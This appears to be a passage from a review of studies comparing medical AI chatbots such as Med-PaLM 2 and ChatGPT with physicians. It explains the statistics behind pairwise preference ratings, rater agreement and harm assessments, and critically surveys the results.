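Singhal and colleagues checked the Med-PaLM 2 results with a *permutation test*, which repeatedly shuffles the labels showing which source wrote each answer. In each round, every pair independently has a 50% chance of having its two labels swapped. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the gap between the sources was at least as large as the gap with the original labels.

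A tie remains a tie when the labels on the two answers are swapped, so only decided pairs affect the result. When raters compared Med-PaLM 2 with Med-PaLM for inaccurate or irrelevant content, they picked the newer model's answer as worse in about 194 pairs and the older model's in about 227, a gap of 33. Randomly swapping the labels in these 421 decided pairs typically gives a gap of about 21 (√421), and gives a gap of 33 or more about 12% of the time, in line with the published p-value of 0.12. When raters compared Med-PaLM 2 with physicians for demographic bias, the decided pairs split roughly 45 to 14 in the model's favour. That difference is tiny, but chance would produce it only a few times in 100,000.

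The team calculated its confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*. It drew 1,058 pairs at random from the 1,058 real ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. It recalculated the result for 10,000 such samples and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. For the model's share on consensus, the range was 70.2% to 75.5%.

When several raters judge the same pair, the bootstrap should draw whole questions, each with all its ratings. If ten raters judge each of 100 pairs and always agree, the 1,000 verdicts contain only as much information as 100, and an interval based on 1,000 would be about three times too narrow. Singhal and colleagues kept each answer's ratings together when resampling the independent ratings, where several raters had judged each answer. The comparison with physicians had only one rating per pair, so clustering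 made no difference there.

Accounting for clustering by rater might have widened the margins of error substantially. Fifteen physicians judged the pairs, an average of about 70 each. If physicians' own rates of preferring the model typically differ by 10 points from the average, then a sample of fifteen adds a standard error of 2.6 points (10/√15), and the margin on consensus grows from about three points to about six. The model's lead on consensus would still be well outside that margin.

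Testing nine axes also gives nine chances of a false positive. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/9 = 0.0056. All nine p-values in the comparison with physicians were below 0.001, so all nine differences remain significant. The three significant differences between the two models in the preprint's independent ratings had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. They do not remain significant after correction, even counting only the twelve axes on that form, which gives a threshold of 0.0042.

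The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, but no correction can turn one physician's nine judgements of a pair into nine separate observations. The comparison produced about 9,500 verdicts from 1,058 pairs. If a rater's overall impression settled every axis, pooling all the verdicts would make the margin of error look a third of its real size. Counting the axes each side wins is misleading for the same reason. If the axes were independent and raters had no real preference, one side would win at least eight of the nine only about 4% of the time. But if one general impression drives all nine, one side can be expected to win them all, even when the preference is slight. A permutation test can allow for this by swapping all nine verdicts on a pair together and comparing each real gap with the largest gap on any axis in each round.

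### Ranking three or more sources

When a study compares several models and physicians in pairs, researchers often combine the results with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each source a positive number α, its strength, and assumes that source *i* beats source *j* with probability:

P(*i* beats *j*) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ)

The ratio αᵢ/αⱼ is then the odds that *i* beats *j*, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. Doubling every strength doesn't change the model's predictions, so the model can rank sources but can't show whether any of them is safe.

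The Med-PaLM 2 figures on consensus are an example. Among decided pairs, Med-PaLM 2 beat physicians by odds of 72.9 to 11.8, or 6.2, and beat Med-PaLM by odds of 57.3 to 21.5, or 2.7. If the physicians' strength is set at 1, Med-PaLM 2's is 6.2 and Med-PaLM's is 6.2/2.7 = 2.3. The model predicts that Med-PaLM would beat physicians in 70% of decided pairs. No one ran that comparison, so the 70% depends entirely on the assumption that one number per source is enough.

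The assumption can fail, because raters might prefer A to B for its completeness, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its readability. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing such preferences into a single ranking can distort the ranking. This problem seems likely with medical answers, since physicians and Med-PaLM 2 each won on different axes.

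The basic model also has no room for ties. Counting each as half a win for both sides is a common workaround, but it shrinks the odds on consensus from 6.2 to 4.1. Davidson's extension adds a number ν for how readily raters declare a tie:

P(*i* beats *j*) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ + ν√(αᵢαⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(αᵢαⱼ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ + ν√(αᵢαⱼ))

When ν is 0, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Ties become more likely as the two strengths get closer, while the ratio of wins to losses remains αᵢ/αⱼ. For consensus, ν is 0.52 when Med-PaLM 2 is compared with physicians and 0.60 when it is compared with Med-PaLM, close enough for a single value to describe both. For demographic bias, ν is about 40 in the comparison with physicians.

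An older extension, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that raters declare a tie whenever the difference between two answers falls below a threshold (*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2024). Under this model, the ratio of wins to losses no longer equals the ratio of strengths (*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, 2024). *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) unexpectedly found that Davidson's more elaborate model fitted its data worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side or ignoring ties.

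The Bradley-Terry model can also account for position, just as sports statisticians account for home advantage. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a version with both ties and home advantage. Without ties, the model multiplies the strength of the first-shown answer by a constant. In the earlier example, where the AI won 70% of pairs when shown first and 50% when shown second, the constant is about 1.53. The AI's strength relative to the physicians is also 1.53, which means it would win 60% of pairs if position had no effect.

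### Whether raters agree

Two common measures of inter-rater agreement can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ratings. Randolph's kappa, which Singhal and colleagues used, sets chance agreement at one half for a yes-or-no question and one third when the options are A, B and tie, regardless of how often raters choose each option.

*Krippendorff's alpha* does take account of how often they use each one. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

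α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the probability that two ratings differ when drawn at random from the whole pool. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. (This α has nothing to do with the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model.)

Suppose two physicians each check the same 100 answers for possible harm. Each flags three, with no overlap, so they disagree on six answers and agree on the other 94. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.88, which Singhal and colleagues would call very good. For alpha, the observed disagreement is 0.06. Six of the 200 ratings are flags, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 6 × 194/(200 × 199) = 0.0585. Alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.0585, or about −0.03.

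The values change as follows if some of the flags coincide:

| Answers both physicians flag | Raw agreement | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kappa is high in every row, even when the physicians flagged none of the same answers as harmful. Alpha reflects this disagreement, but it changes by a third when they agree on one more flag, so a study with so few flags can't estimate it well.

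Researchers disagree about which measure suits rare problems. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) added Randolph's kappa for much the same reason that Singhal and colleagues chose it: when most ratings fall into one category, a different kappa can be low even though raters agree on nearly everything. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* calls this the kappa paradox. *RedactionBench* (2026), which concerns the removal of sensitive text from documents, instead uses alpha to correct for the high agreement that a careless rater could reach by marking everything as safe, since most text needs no removal.

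The second argument is better for medical safety, because agreement on the 94 harmless answers matters little if the two physicians can't agree on which of the others are dangerous. But studies should report raw agreement alongside alpha, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends, because alpha may be low when nearly all the answers fall in one category, even if the raters were careful. Studies could also report how many of the flagged answers both raters flagged, which in this example is none of the six.

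In a pairwise comparison, alpha even depends on how researchers record the choices. Krichevsky and colleagues report an alpha of 0.943 for which answer was better. Their three raters chose the chatbot's answer in only three of 210 judgements. The 0.943 is consistent with recording each choice as answer A or answer B, with the order randomised for each pair. Recorded as "physician" or "chatbot", the same choices give an alpha of about −0.01, because they hardly vary when raters almost always pick the same source. The raters agreed much less on whether an answer contained false information (alpha 0.486) than on which answer was better.

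## Overall preference between chatbot and physician replies to patients

In the simplest pairwise comparison, evaluators judge only which reply is better. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) made this format widely known a month before the Med-PaLM 2 preprint. In that study, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's replies to physicians' in 78.6% of judgements. Later results range from an equally strong preference for the chatbot to a near-unanimous preference for physicians.

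### ChatGPT against volunteer physicians on Reddit

The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can ask a medical question and volunteers reply. Moderators check the credentials of those who say they are physicians. The team randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with a question and a verified physician's reply. Privacy law prevented them from giving ChatGPT real messages from a health system, and removing the identifying details might have changed the questions. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each Reddit question into a new session. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

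Three evaluators from a group of five licensed health professionals judged each exchange. They saw the full question and both replies in random order, with phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They first chose the better reply and could not call a tie. Then they rated each reply from 1 to 5 on the quality of its information and on empathy.

| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
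| Preferred, out of 585 judgements | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

The published confidence interval for the preference for ChatGPT is 75.0% to 81.8%. Each question was judged three times, and allowing for possible correlation between those judgements could widen the margin of error to nearly six points either way, which is still far smaller than ChatGPT's lead.

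Poor physician replies can't explain all of ChatGPT's lead. Even if ChatGPT won every judgement on the 27.2% of questions where the physician's reply was less than acceptable, it must also have won (78.6 − 27.2)/72.8, or about 71%, of the judgements on the rest.

A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer, while the average question had 180. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physician replies longer than the median, evaluators preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of judgements. The figure fell to 62.0% for the longest quarter. Replies in that quarter could be as short as about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average, so the analysis doesn't show which replies evaluators would prefer at equal length. Physicians who wrote more probably also gave the question more thought, so the effects of length and effort are hard to separate.

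In the sample exchanges, evaluators' overall preferences did not always match their ratings for quality and empathy. One person had run into a metal bar and had a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and advised going straight to an emergency room if any appeared within a day. Evaluators rated this reply slightly higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's, which scored much higher for empathy. On a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT scored higher on both scales, but two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's reply.

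Ayers and colleagues did not have evaluators rate harm or accuracy separately. Evaluators could consider accuracy when rating quality and choosing the better reply, but they did not have to check either reply for false statements. When one person asked about a swallowed toothpick, ChatGPT mentioned that a toothpick can puncture the digestive tract, but said it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed if there were no symptoms. This advice is doubtful because a sharp object can injure the bowel well after someone swallows it. All three evaluators preferred this reply and gave it 4.67 for quality. An evaluator who worried about the reassurance could only have lowered that score.

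The five evaluators were co-authors of the paper. Hiding the source should have limited any bias, but ChatGPT's replies were four times as long as the physicians', and the paper reports no test of whether evaluators could tell them apart. No patients took part. The team concluded only that chatbots might draft replies for physicians to edit, and that randomised trials should test whether this helps. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a replication that also varied the stated author, again found higher ratings for the chatbot among a large online sample, so the preference does not depend on those five people.

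### Later comparisons

*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (Blankson, 2026) is the closest successor to the study by Ayers and colleagues. In spring 2025, 52 physicians from several continents each ranked three replies to each of three questions from the same Reddit forum. One reply came from a verified physician and the others from GPT-4 and Meta AI. GPT-4's reply ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%), almost exactly the share Ayers and colleagues found.

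The agreement is notable because the evaluators were not co-authors and the physicians' replies came from a pool of highly rated ones. But the study is small, with 20 questions and a margin of error of at least six points, and the invitation told physicians that it compared AI with doctors. Blankson reports that the preference held in every region, but Europe and the Americas outside North America had only one respondent each.

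Other teams took both the questions and the physicians' answers from elsewhere:

- Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, used a German website where specialists answer patients' questions.
- Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, used a Chinese question-and-answer book about inflammatory bowel disease.
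- He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, used paid online consultations about autism, also in Chinese. They tested GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.
- Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, used messages between Chinese oncologists and their patients.

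The table adds the drug-therapy comparison from Hannover by Krichevsky and colleagues.

| Study and models | Questions | Who wrote the comparator answers | Who judged | Blinding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blankson: GPT-4, Meta AI | 20 from r/AskDocs | Volunteer physicians | 52 physicians | Source hidden, random order | GPT-4 ranked above the physician in 79% of comparisons |
| Armbruster and colleagues: GPT-4 | 100 from a German website | The website's specialists | 64 patients, 15 specialists | Source hidden | Both groups rated ChatGPT higher for empathy and usefulness |
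| Yan and colleagues: GPT-3.5 | 263 from a book on bowel disease | Specialists, with some help from patients | 3 specialists, 3 patients | Source hidden, but two raters noticed two styles | ChatGPT preferred in 48.4% of 1,578 judgements |
| He and colleagues: GPT-4, ERNIE Bot | 239 from paid consultations on autism | The platform's physicians | 3 senior physicians | Source hidden, random order | Physicians chosen in 46.9% of 717 judgements, GPT-4 in 34.9%, ERNIE Bot in 18.3% |
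| Bai and colleagues: GPT-4 | 4,257 records of messages about cancer | 17 oncologists | 3 oncologists, 20 patients | Disclaimers removed, random order | Patients trusted both equally on education, but oncologists more on decisions |
| Krichevsky and colleagues: GPT-3.5 | 70 from hospital staff about medicines | A drug information centre | 3 physicians | Source hidden, but raters recognised nearly every chatbot answer | Physicians preferred in 97% to 100% of pairs, depending on the rater |

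The studies by Bai and colleagues and Armbruster and colleagues collected ratings of each reply but did not ask raters to choose the one they preferred. In the autism study, physicians received 46.9% of the votes, which is not a majority, and the two chatbots shared the rest. Excluding the votes for ERNIE Bot, physicians won 336 of 586, or 57%. That would be their share against GPT-4 alone if the raters who chose ERNIE Bot had otherwise split between physicians and GPT-4 in the same proportion as the other raters.

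### The effort behind the physician's reply

The physicians in these studies wrote under very different conditions. The Reddit volunteers were unpaid and often wrote only a sentence or two. The autism specialists' patients had paid for a consultation, which He and colleagues suggest may make physicians more diligent. The book on bowel disease drew on seven years of exchanges with patients and had reached its ninth printing. Eight experienced specialists led the work on it, and 55 other practitioners contributed. In Hannover, staff discussed every draft with a senior physician, who had to approve it before it was sent. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that a reply took between 30 minutes and two hours.

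Physicians won 21% of judgements in the Reddit study, 52% in the book study and at least 97% in the Hannover study. All three studies used GPT-3.5, so differences in model generation can't explain the spread. ChatGPT's odds of winning were 3.7 (78.6 to 21.4) against the Reddit physicians and 0.94 (48.4 to 51.6) against the book. If ChatGPT's answers were equally good in both studies, the book's answers would be about four times as strong as the Reddit replies under a Bradley-Terry model. The questions, raters and languages also differed, so the comparator may explain only part of that gap.

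The Reddit data point the same way, since physicians' share rose from 21% overall to 38% for their longest replies. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, used r/AskDocs replies alongside answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They included the physicians' replies as examples of public answers, "rather than as benchmarks of physician performance", and did not know the writers' specialties or experience. This is sensible, because outperforming such replies is useful evidence that a chatbot can improve on free forum advice, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with a physician who has time to answer properly.

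Effort can't fully explain which answers people preferred. The book probably took more work per answer than the drug information centre's replies, yet it only tied with ChatGPT. The physicians in the nine-axis Med-PaLM 2 study had unlimited time and still lost. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients rated ChatGPT's answers 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than human-written text from institutional websites. Some patients found the websites superficial, so careful editing apparently doesn't help if the writers leave out what patients want to know.

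*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers with those of newer models. Five physicians submitted 25 dilemmas from their own practice. Trained researchers answered each one after searching the medical literature without AI, and so did GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the medical tool OpenEvidence, without that search procedure. All four sets of answers were similar in length, layout and style. The physicians rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not significantly higher overall. None of the three differences remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the form's eight items. The result is closer to a tie than the lopsided result from Hannover, although the human answers came from researchers, not physicians.

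None of these studies varied physicians' effort while keeping the questions the same. A direct test would have the same physicians answer randomly chosen questions in two minutes and the rest in thirty, then measure how far the chatbot's share of preferences falls when physicians have more time.

### General questions and particular patients

Chatbots may do better when patients want an explanation than when they need a decision. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* reports higher accuracy and completeness for chatbots than for experts, but its researchers deliberately chose general questions they expected chatbots to answer correctly. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, patients rated ChatGPT and gastroenterologists about equally overall but preferred the gastroenterologists' answers on treatment, which they liked for being short and focused. In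 Hannover, 68 of the 70 questions concerned a particular patient, and more than half involved possible drug interactions.

Bai and colleagues tested the distinction directly by sorting 4,257 records into education, such as explaining a scan, and decisions, such as choosing a treatment. Patients found about 78% of education replies at least moderately trustworthy, whether they came from oncologists or GPT-4. For decisions, the shares were 93% for the oncologists and 51% for GPT-4. Both categories used the same model, panels and group of oncologists.

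The accuracy results are much less clear. The published counts don't support the paper's claim that the oncologists on the panel found GPT-4 significantly less accurate than physicians on decisions but not on education. The panel found errors in a larger share of GPT-4's replies than of the physicians' on both tasks, and the gap was wider on education (7.6% versus 4.9%) than on decisions (3.1% versus 2.0%). A chi-square test, which checks whether two shares differ by more than chance would explain, gives p-values of about 0.0002 for education and 0.03 for decisions.

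The physician's knowledge of the patient may matter more than whether the question asks for a decision. Patients who already had an oncologist often left their treatment history out of a message because the oncologist knew it. Bai and colleagues give the example of a patient who mentions nausea and poor appetite. The oncologist would consider chemotherapy or the tumour as the cause, while GPT-4, without the history, might suggest changes in diet. On Reddit, physicians and the chatbot both had only the post to work from, which removed one of the physicians' main advantages.

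Local knowledge helped physicians in the autism consultations too. Patients asked for a good specialist or a suitable Chinese book, and physicians handled these requests better than GPT-4. The model matched physicians on correctness and scored higher on empathy, but raters found its replies less useful, and those replies could fail to give families what they had asked for.

Physicians don't always do better on patient-specific drug questions, though. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues, in which clinicians had sent 49 medication questions to a similar advisory service. The study's raters judged GPT-3.5's answers at least as good as the physicians' for 80% of the questions, and GPT-4's for 98%. They were neither blinded nor independent, so the result is weaker evidence than the high percentages suggest. Blinding also failed in Hannover, so these two opposite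 results can't settle whether physicians or chatbots answer such questions better.

### Language and model version

The clearest results in favour of physicians came from studies in Chinese and German. Krichevsky and colleagues note that English made up about 93% of ChatGPT's training text, and they entered the staff's questions in German without explaining the medical abbreviations. Yan and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the Chinese word for "hormone", which patients with bowel disease use to mean steroid drugs. They asked all their questions in one long session to supply context, and added up to three clarifications when ChatGPT misunderstood. Even so, ChatGPT once interpreted the names of common drugs as scientific names of mosquitoes and kept to that interpretation when questioned.

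But Armbruster and colleagues also worked in German, and both patients and specialists rated GPT-4 above the website's physicians. The specialists gave GPT-4's answers 4.51 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.55 for the physicians'. ERNIE Bot scored below GPT-4 on all four scales in the study by He and colleagues, who had expected it to benefit from its larger share of Chinese training text. Language probably caused some individual errors in these studies, but it doesn't predict which source gets higher ratings.

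GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on Reddit questions, where each won 79% of comparisons with a physician. If the physician's reply is very short, a better model may have little left to gain. The Danish figures suggest that harder questions leave more room for improvement.

The strongest results for physicians come from the autism, bowel disease and Hannover studies, whose teams all collected their chatbot answers in 2023, although two of the papers appeared in 2025. More recently, *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* reports that raters preferred a chatbot's answers to cardiologists' on cardiac amyloidosis, a specialised subject, after the chatbot's makers supplied it with clinical guidelines. Raters had to choose one answer from each pair, as in the Reddit study. This one result with a purpose-built tool doesn't show that general chatbots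 have overtaken specialists, but the 2023 results are no longer good evidence against that.

### Patients and specialists as raters

The raters' expertise matters most when they judge accuracy. In Hannover, a specialist with 23 years of experience reported false information in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, while two less experienced colleagues reported it in 32 and 23. The specialist also found more errors in the physicians' answers, 12 compared with four and five, partly because the raters sometimes counted omissions as errors. For example, one physician did not mention the bleeding risk of taking aspirin with another blood thinner. ChatGPT's worst mistakes were plainly false statements, such as describing Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller.

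Patients and specialists can disagree about the same answers. Yan and colleagues found that doctors judged the book's answers more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients judged ChatGPT's more accurate. In a Canadian study led by Carrie Ye, patients rated AI and physician answers about equally, but rheumatologists rated the AI answers lower for accuracy, readability and completeness, according to the news report *Can ChatGPT-4 answer patients' questions about rheumatology?*

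Expert raters don't always prefer physicians' replies, however. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, lay volunteers ranked chatbots well above urologists, and experts found the two about equally accurate. The specialists recruited by Armbruster and colleagues preferred GPT-4 even in their own fields. Blankson's physicians preferred it too, but many were surgeons or anaesthetists judging general questions, so they may have been little better able than other doctors to notice a specialised error.

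Education may influence preference among patients as well. *ChatGPT vs. neurologists* asked 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis to compare ChatGPT's answers to four common questions with those of a group of neurologists. Graduates were less likely than people with a high-school education to prefer ChatGPT. Participants found ChatGPT more empathetic but were no more satisfied with its answers.

ChatGPT's advantage on empathy is the most consistent finding in this literature. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* found it in 13 of 15 studies from 2023 and 2024; the exceptions were two dermatology studies. The average difference was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, found a slightly larger effect. But many of the ratings came from people who had not asked the question,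 and doctors may misjudge what patients find empathetic. In the cancer study, the oncologists on the panel rated GPT-4's replies as more empathetic than their colleagues' replies for both kinds of message, but patients found the physicians' replies more empathetic, especially on decisions. Bai and colleagues suspect that long replies seemed caring to doctors but left patients unsure what mattered.

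Patients were also poor at noticing risky advice. At least one specialist flagged 16 of the 100 GPT-4 answers on the German website as potentially harmful, usually because they recommended too much or too little investigation or treatment. The specialists often disagreed, and only one answer was flagged by two of its three raters. Still, specialists on average rated the flagged answers as less useful and less correct than the others, while patients rated them just as useful and empathetic. Recognising the danger sometimes took specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

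## Specialists ranking answers to questions from real care

On the German website, only raters who knew the field noticed some of the risky advice. Singhal and colleagues included specialist raters in a small pilot, which they added to the journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 paper. They took questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, collected answers from specialists, generalists and the model, and had both specialists and generalists rank all three. Most comparisons of physicians and AI use simulated cases instead, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026).

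### From 100 questions to 20

The questions came from a service at Stanford Medicine. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. A clinician emailed a question, such as which of two treatments works better in a kind of patient that trials rarely include. A team of four helped define the patients, treatments and outcome, searched the records of 3.1 million Stanford patients or a larger set of insurance claims, and wrote a report. The median wait was five days. The team completed 83 of the first 100 requests, and 10 of its reports led to a change in patient care.

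These questions are much harder than "Is blood in phlegm serious?", and they have no answer key. The reports can't serve as one, because when Callahan and colleagues tested their method on drugs and outcomes that have no real connection, 17 to 20% of cases still showed a significant effect. Singhal and colleagues asked their raters which answer was most useful, not which was correct.

The researchers started with the 100 questions that clinicians had sent between February 2017 and September 2018. Some depended on information that no outside physician or model could have, such as how often Stanford ordered a particular test. Removing these left 66. Three clinicians each independently picked a third of the 66, then settled their differences to reach a final 20. None of the three had access to Med-PaLM 2, so they couldn't favour questions it answered well. The 20 questions covered eight specialties,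 including dermatology, cardiology and infectious disease, with two or three questions in each.

### Who wrote and who ranked

For each question, a generalist wrote one answer and a specialist in the asking doctor's field wrote another. Both could use any reference and had no time limit.

Med-PaLM 2 used Google search in this pilot, whereas it answered without searching in the consumer-question study. It wrote a draft, split the draft into separate claims and generated search queries to check them. It then summarised each study and website the search returned, and wrote a final answer from the question and the summaries. The team left the draft out of this final step to keep the model from relying too heavily on its first answer. The pilot's results therefore apply to the model with this search procedure, not to the model alone.

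Eleven generalists and one specialist in the matching field ranked the three answers to each question. The answers appeared in random order without their sources, and no one who had written answers rated any. On the form, raters chose which "model response" was most, second most and least useful "as an answer to your original question". But people had written two of the three responses, and the raters had not asked the question. A rater who took the form's wording literally would have thought that all three came from models, which may have helped the blinding.

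The team then extracted pairwise preferences from the rankings:

| | Specialist raters (one per question) | Generalist raters (eleven per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the model's answer to the generalist's | 65% | about 50% |
| Preferred the specialist's answer to the model's | about 60% | about 60% |

Each question had one specialist rater, so 65% is 13 of 20 rankings, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 85%. Twenty coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The specialists' 60% is 12 of 20, and coin tosses would be at least that uneven half the time. The generalists produced 220 rankings, but they ranked the same 20 sets of answers, so their figures are also less certain than they would be with 220 independent rankings.

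Singhal and colleagues suggest that highly specialised raters may become important for distinguishing models from physicians as models approach human performance. That may well be true, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. The difference between 65% and 50% is three questions, and another specialist might have ranked those three differently. The two groups of raters agreed on the choice between the specialist's answer and the model's.

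If the difference is real, specialist knowledge made raters harsher on the generalists' answers but not on the model's, which a sceptic of the model would not expect. A specialist may see what a generalist has missed, while another generalist would probably miss it too.

Whether a specialist wrote the answer seems to matter more. Both groups of raters ranked the specialists' answers above the model's, but neither group did so for the generalists' answers. These results are also too small to be conclusive.

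### What 20 questions can show about harm

The same twelve raters also judged each answer separately for harm. They said whether it contained anything "so incorrect as to cause patient harm".

| Answers judged harmless, out of 20 | Med-PaLM 2 | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| By more than 80% of the eleven generalist raters | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| By the one specialist rater | 17 | 19 | 18 |

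A majority of the generalists considered the answers from all three sources harmless. A stricter rule required more than 80% of the eleven generalists (at least nine) to agree, so three objections were enough to fail an answer. Under that rule, 12 of the 60 answers failed. The specialists' answers did worst, although the same raters had ranked them as the most useful.

An earlier study of the same service suggests why the voting rule matters so much. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs*, Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023) gave two OpenAI models 66 of the service's questions, filtered from a longer list by different rules. Twelve physicians judged the answers with almost the same harm question. No answer was harmful by majority vote, but 22 answers drew an objection from at least one physician. Agreement was very low (Fleiss kappa 0.09), though this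 measure, like Krippendorff's alpha, can be low simply because problems are rare. The physicians disagreed, for example, about whether invented references were harmful, and nine of GPT-4's answers contained them.

The specialists raised few objections on harm, but by majority vote they judged that only 13 of GPT-4's 66 answers agreed with the Stanford report and would have led to the same action, while 15 disagreed. Some disagreement would be expected because the reports used local patient data that the models couldn't see.

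In the abstract of the Med-PaLM 2 paper, Singhal and colleagues write that both groups of raters judged the model to be as safe as physicians. In the results section, they write only that there was no sign of a substantial difference, and the data support only this weaker statement. The specialist raters objected to three of the model's 20 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of 3% to 38%, and to one of the generalists' answers, which is compatible with a rate of up to 25%. With ranges this wide, the model could be safer than a generalist or several times as dangerous.

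The pilot could detect only a large difference in harm. Even if the raters had found no harmful answers from the generalists, they would have had to find six out of 20 (30%) from the model for a paired test to show a statistically significant difference (five gives a p-value of 0.06 and six gives 0.03). Rare but severe errors are even harder to detect. If one answer in a hundred could kill a patient, a sample of 20 would contain no such answer 82% of the time. Singhal and colleagues describe the exercise as a pilot and did not aim for a large evaluation.

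### Six AI systems on 100 clinicians' queries

A larger comparison on real queries appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It began as an automated test in which *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general-purpose models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The test used exam questions and HealthBench, and another model graded the answers. The journal's editors asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians, and the published *Peer Review File* records how the team added one.

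The team took 100 anonymous queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had sent to its internal version of GPT during routine care. Six systems answered them: the three general-purpose models (in their newest versions at the time), the two clinical products, and the AI Overview shown above Google's search results. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each answer received scores from three clinicians, drawn at random, for a total of 1,800 sets of ratings.

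Raters scored each answer independently rather than comparing answers in pairs. They gave each answer 1 to 4 points on clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians, and separately flagged harmful content and hallucinations (made-up statements). They could add notes, and the team later sorted the notes on low-scoring answers by type of error.

| System | Mean score (1 to 4) | Queries refused | Notes reporting a safety-critical omission |
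|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 3 |

The three general-purpose models scored higher than the other three systems, and every significant difference was between these two groups. OpenEvidence fell furthest behind on clarity, where it averaged 2.84. All twelve clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical products, but they agreed poorly on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20), mostly because they chose neighbouring scores. Averaging over 100 queries can still produce a reliable ranking from such noisy ratings.

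The team found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content (p = 0.55) or hallucinations (p = 0.42). The test statistics were 4.00 for harm and 5.00 for hallucinations, which are the values the test would give if two of 600 answers were flagged for harm and one for hallucination. Other counts can produce the same values, but the result may well rest on a handful of answers.

The team also reports high agreement on the harm flag, 0.86 on a measure that is the same as Randolph's kappa for yes-or-no questions. This means that 93% of pairs of raters agreed. When three raters split on an answer, two of the three pairs disagree, so 7% disagreement implies that the raters split on roughly one answer in ten. If most of these splits were one clinician flagging an answer that the other two accepted, few of those answers would count as harmful by majority vote.

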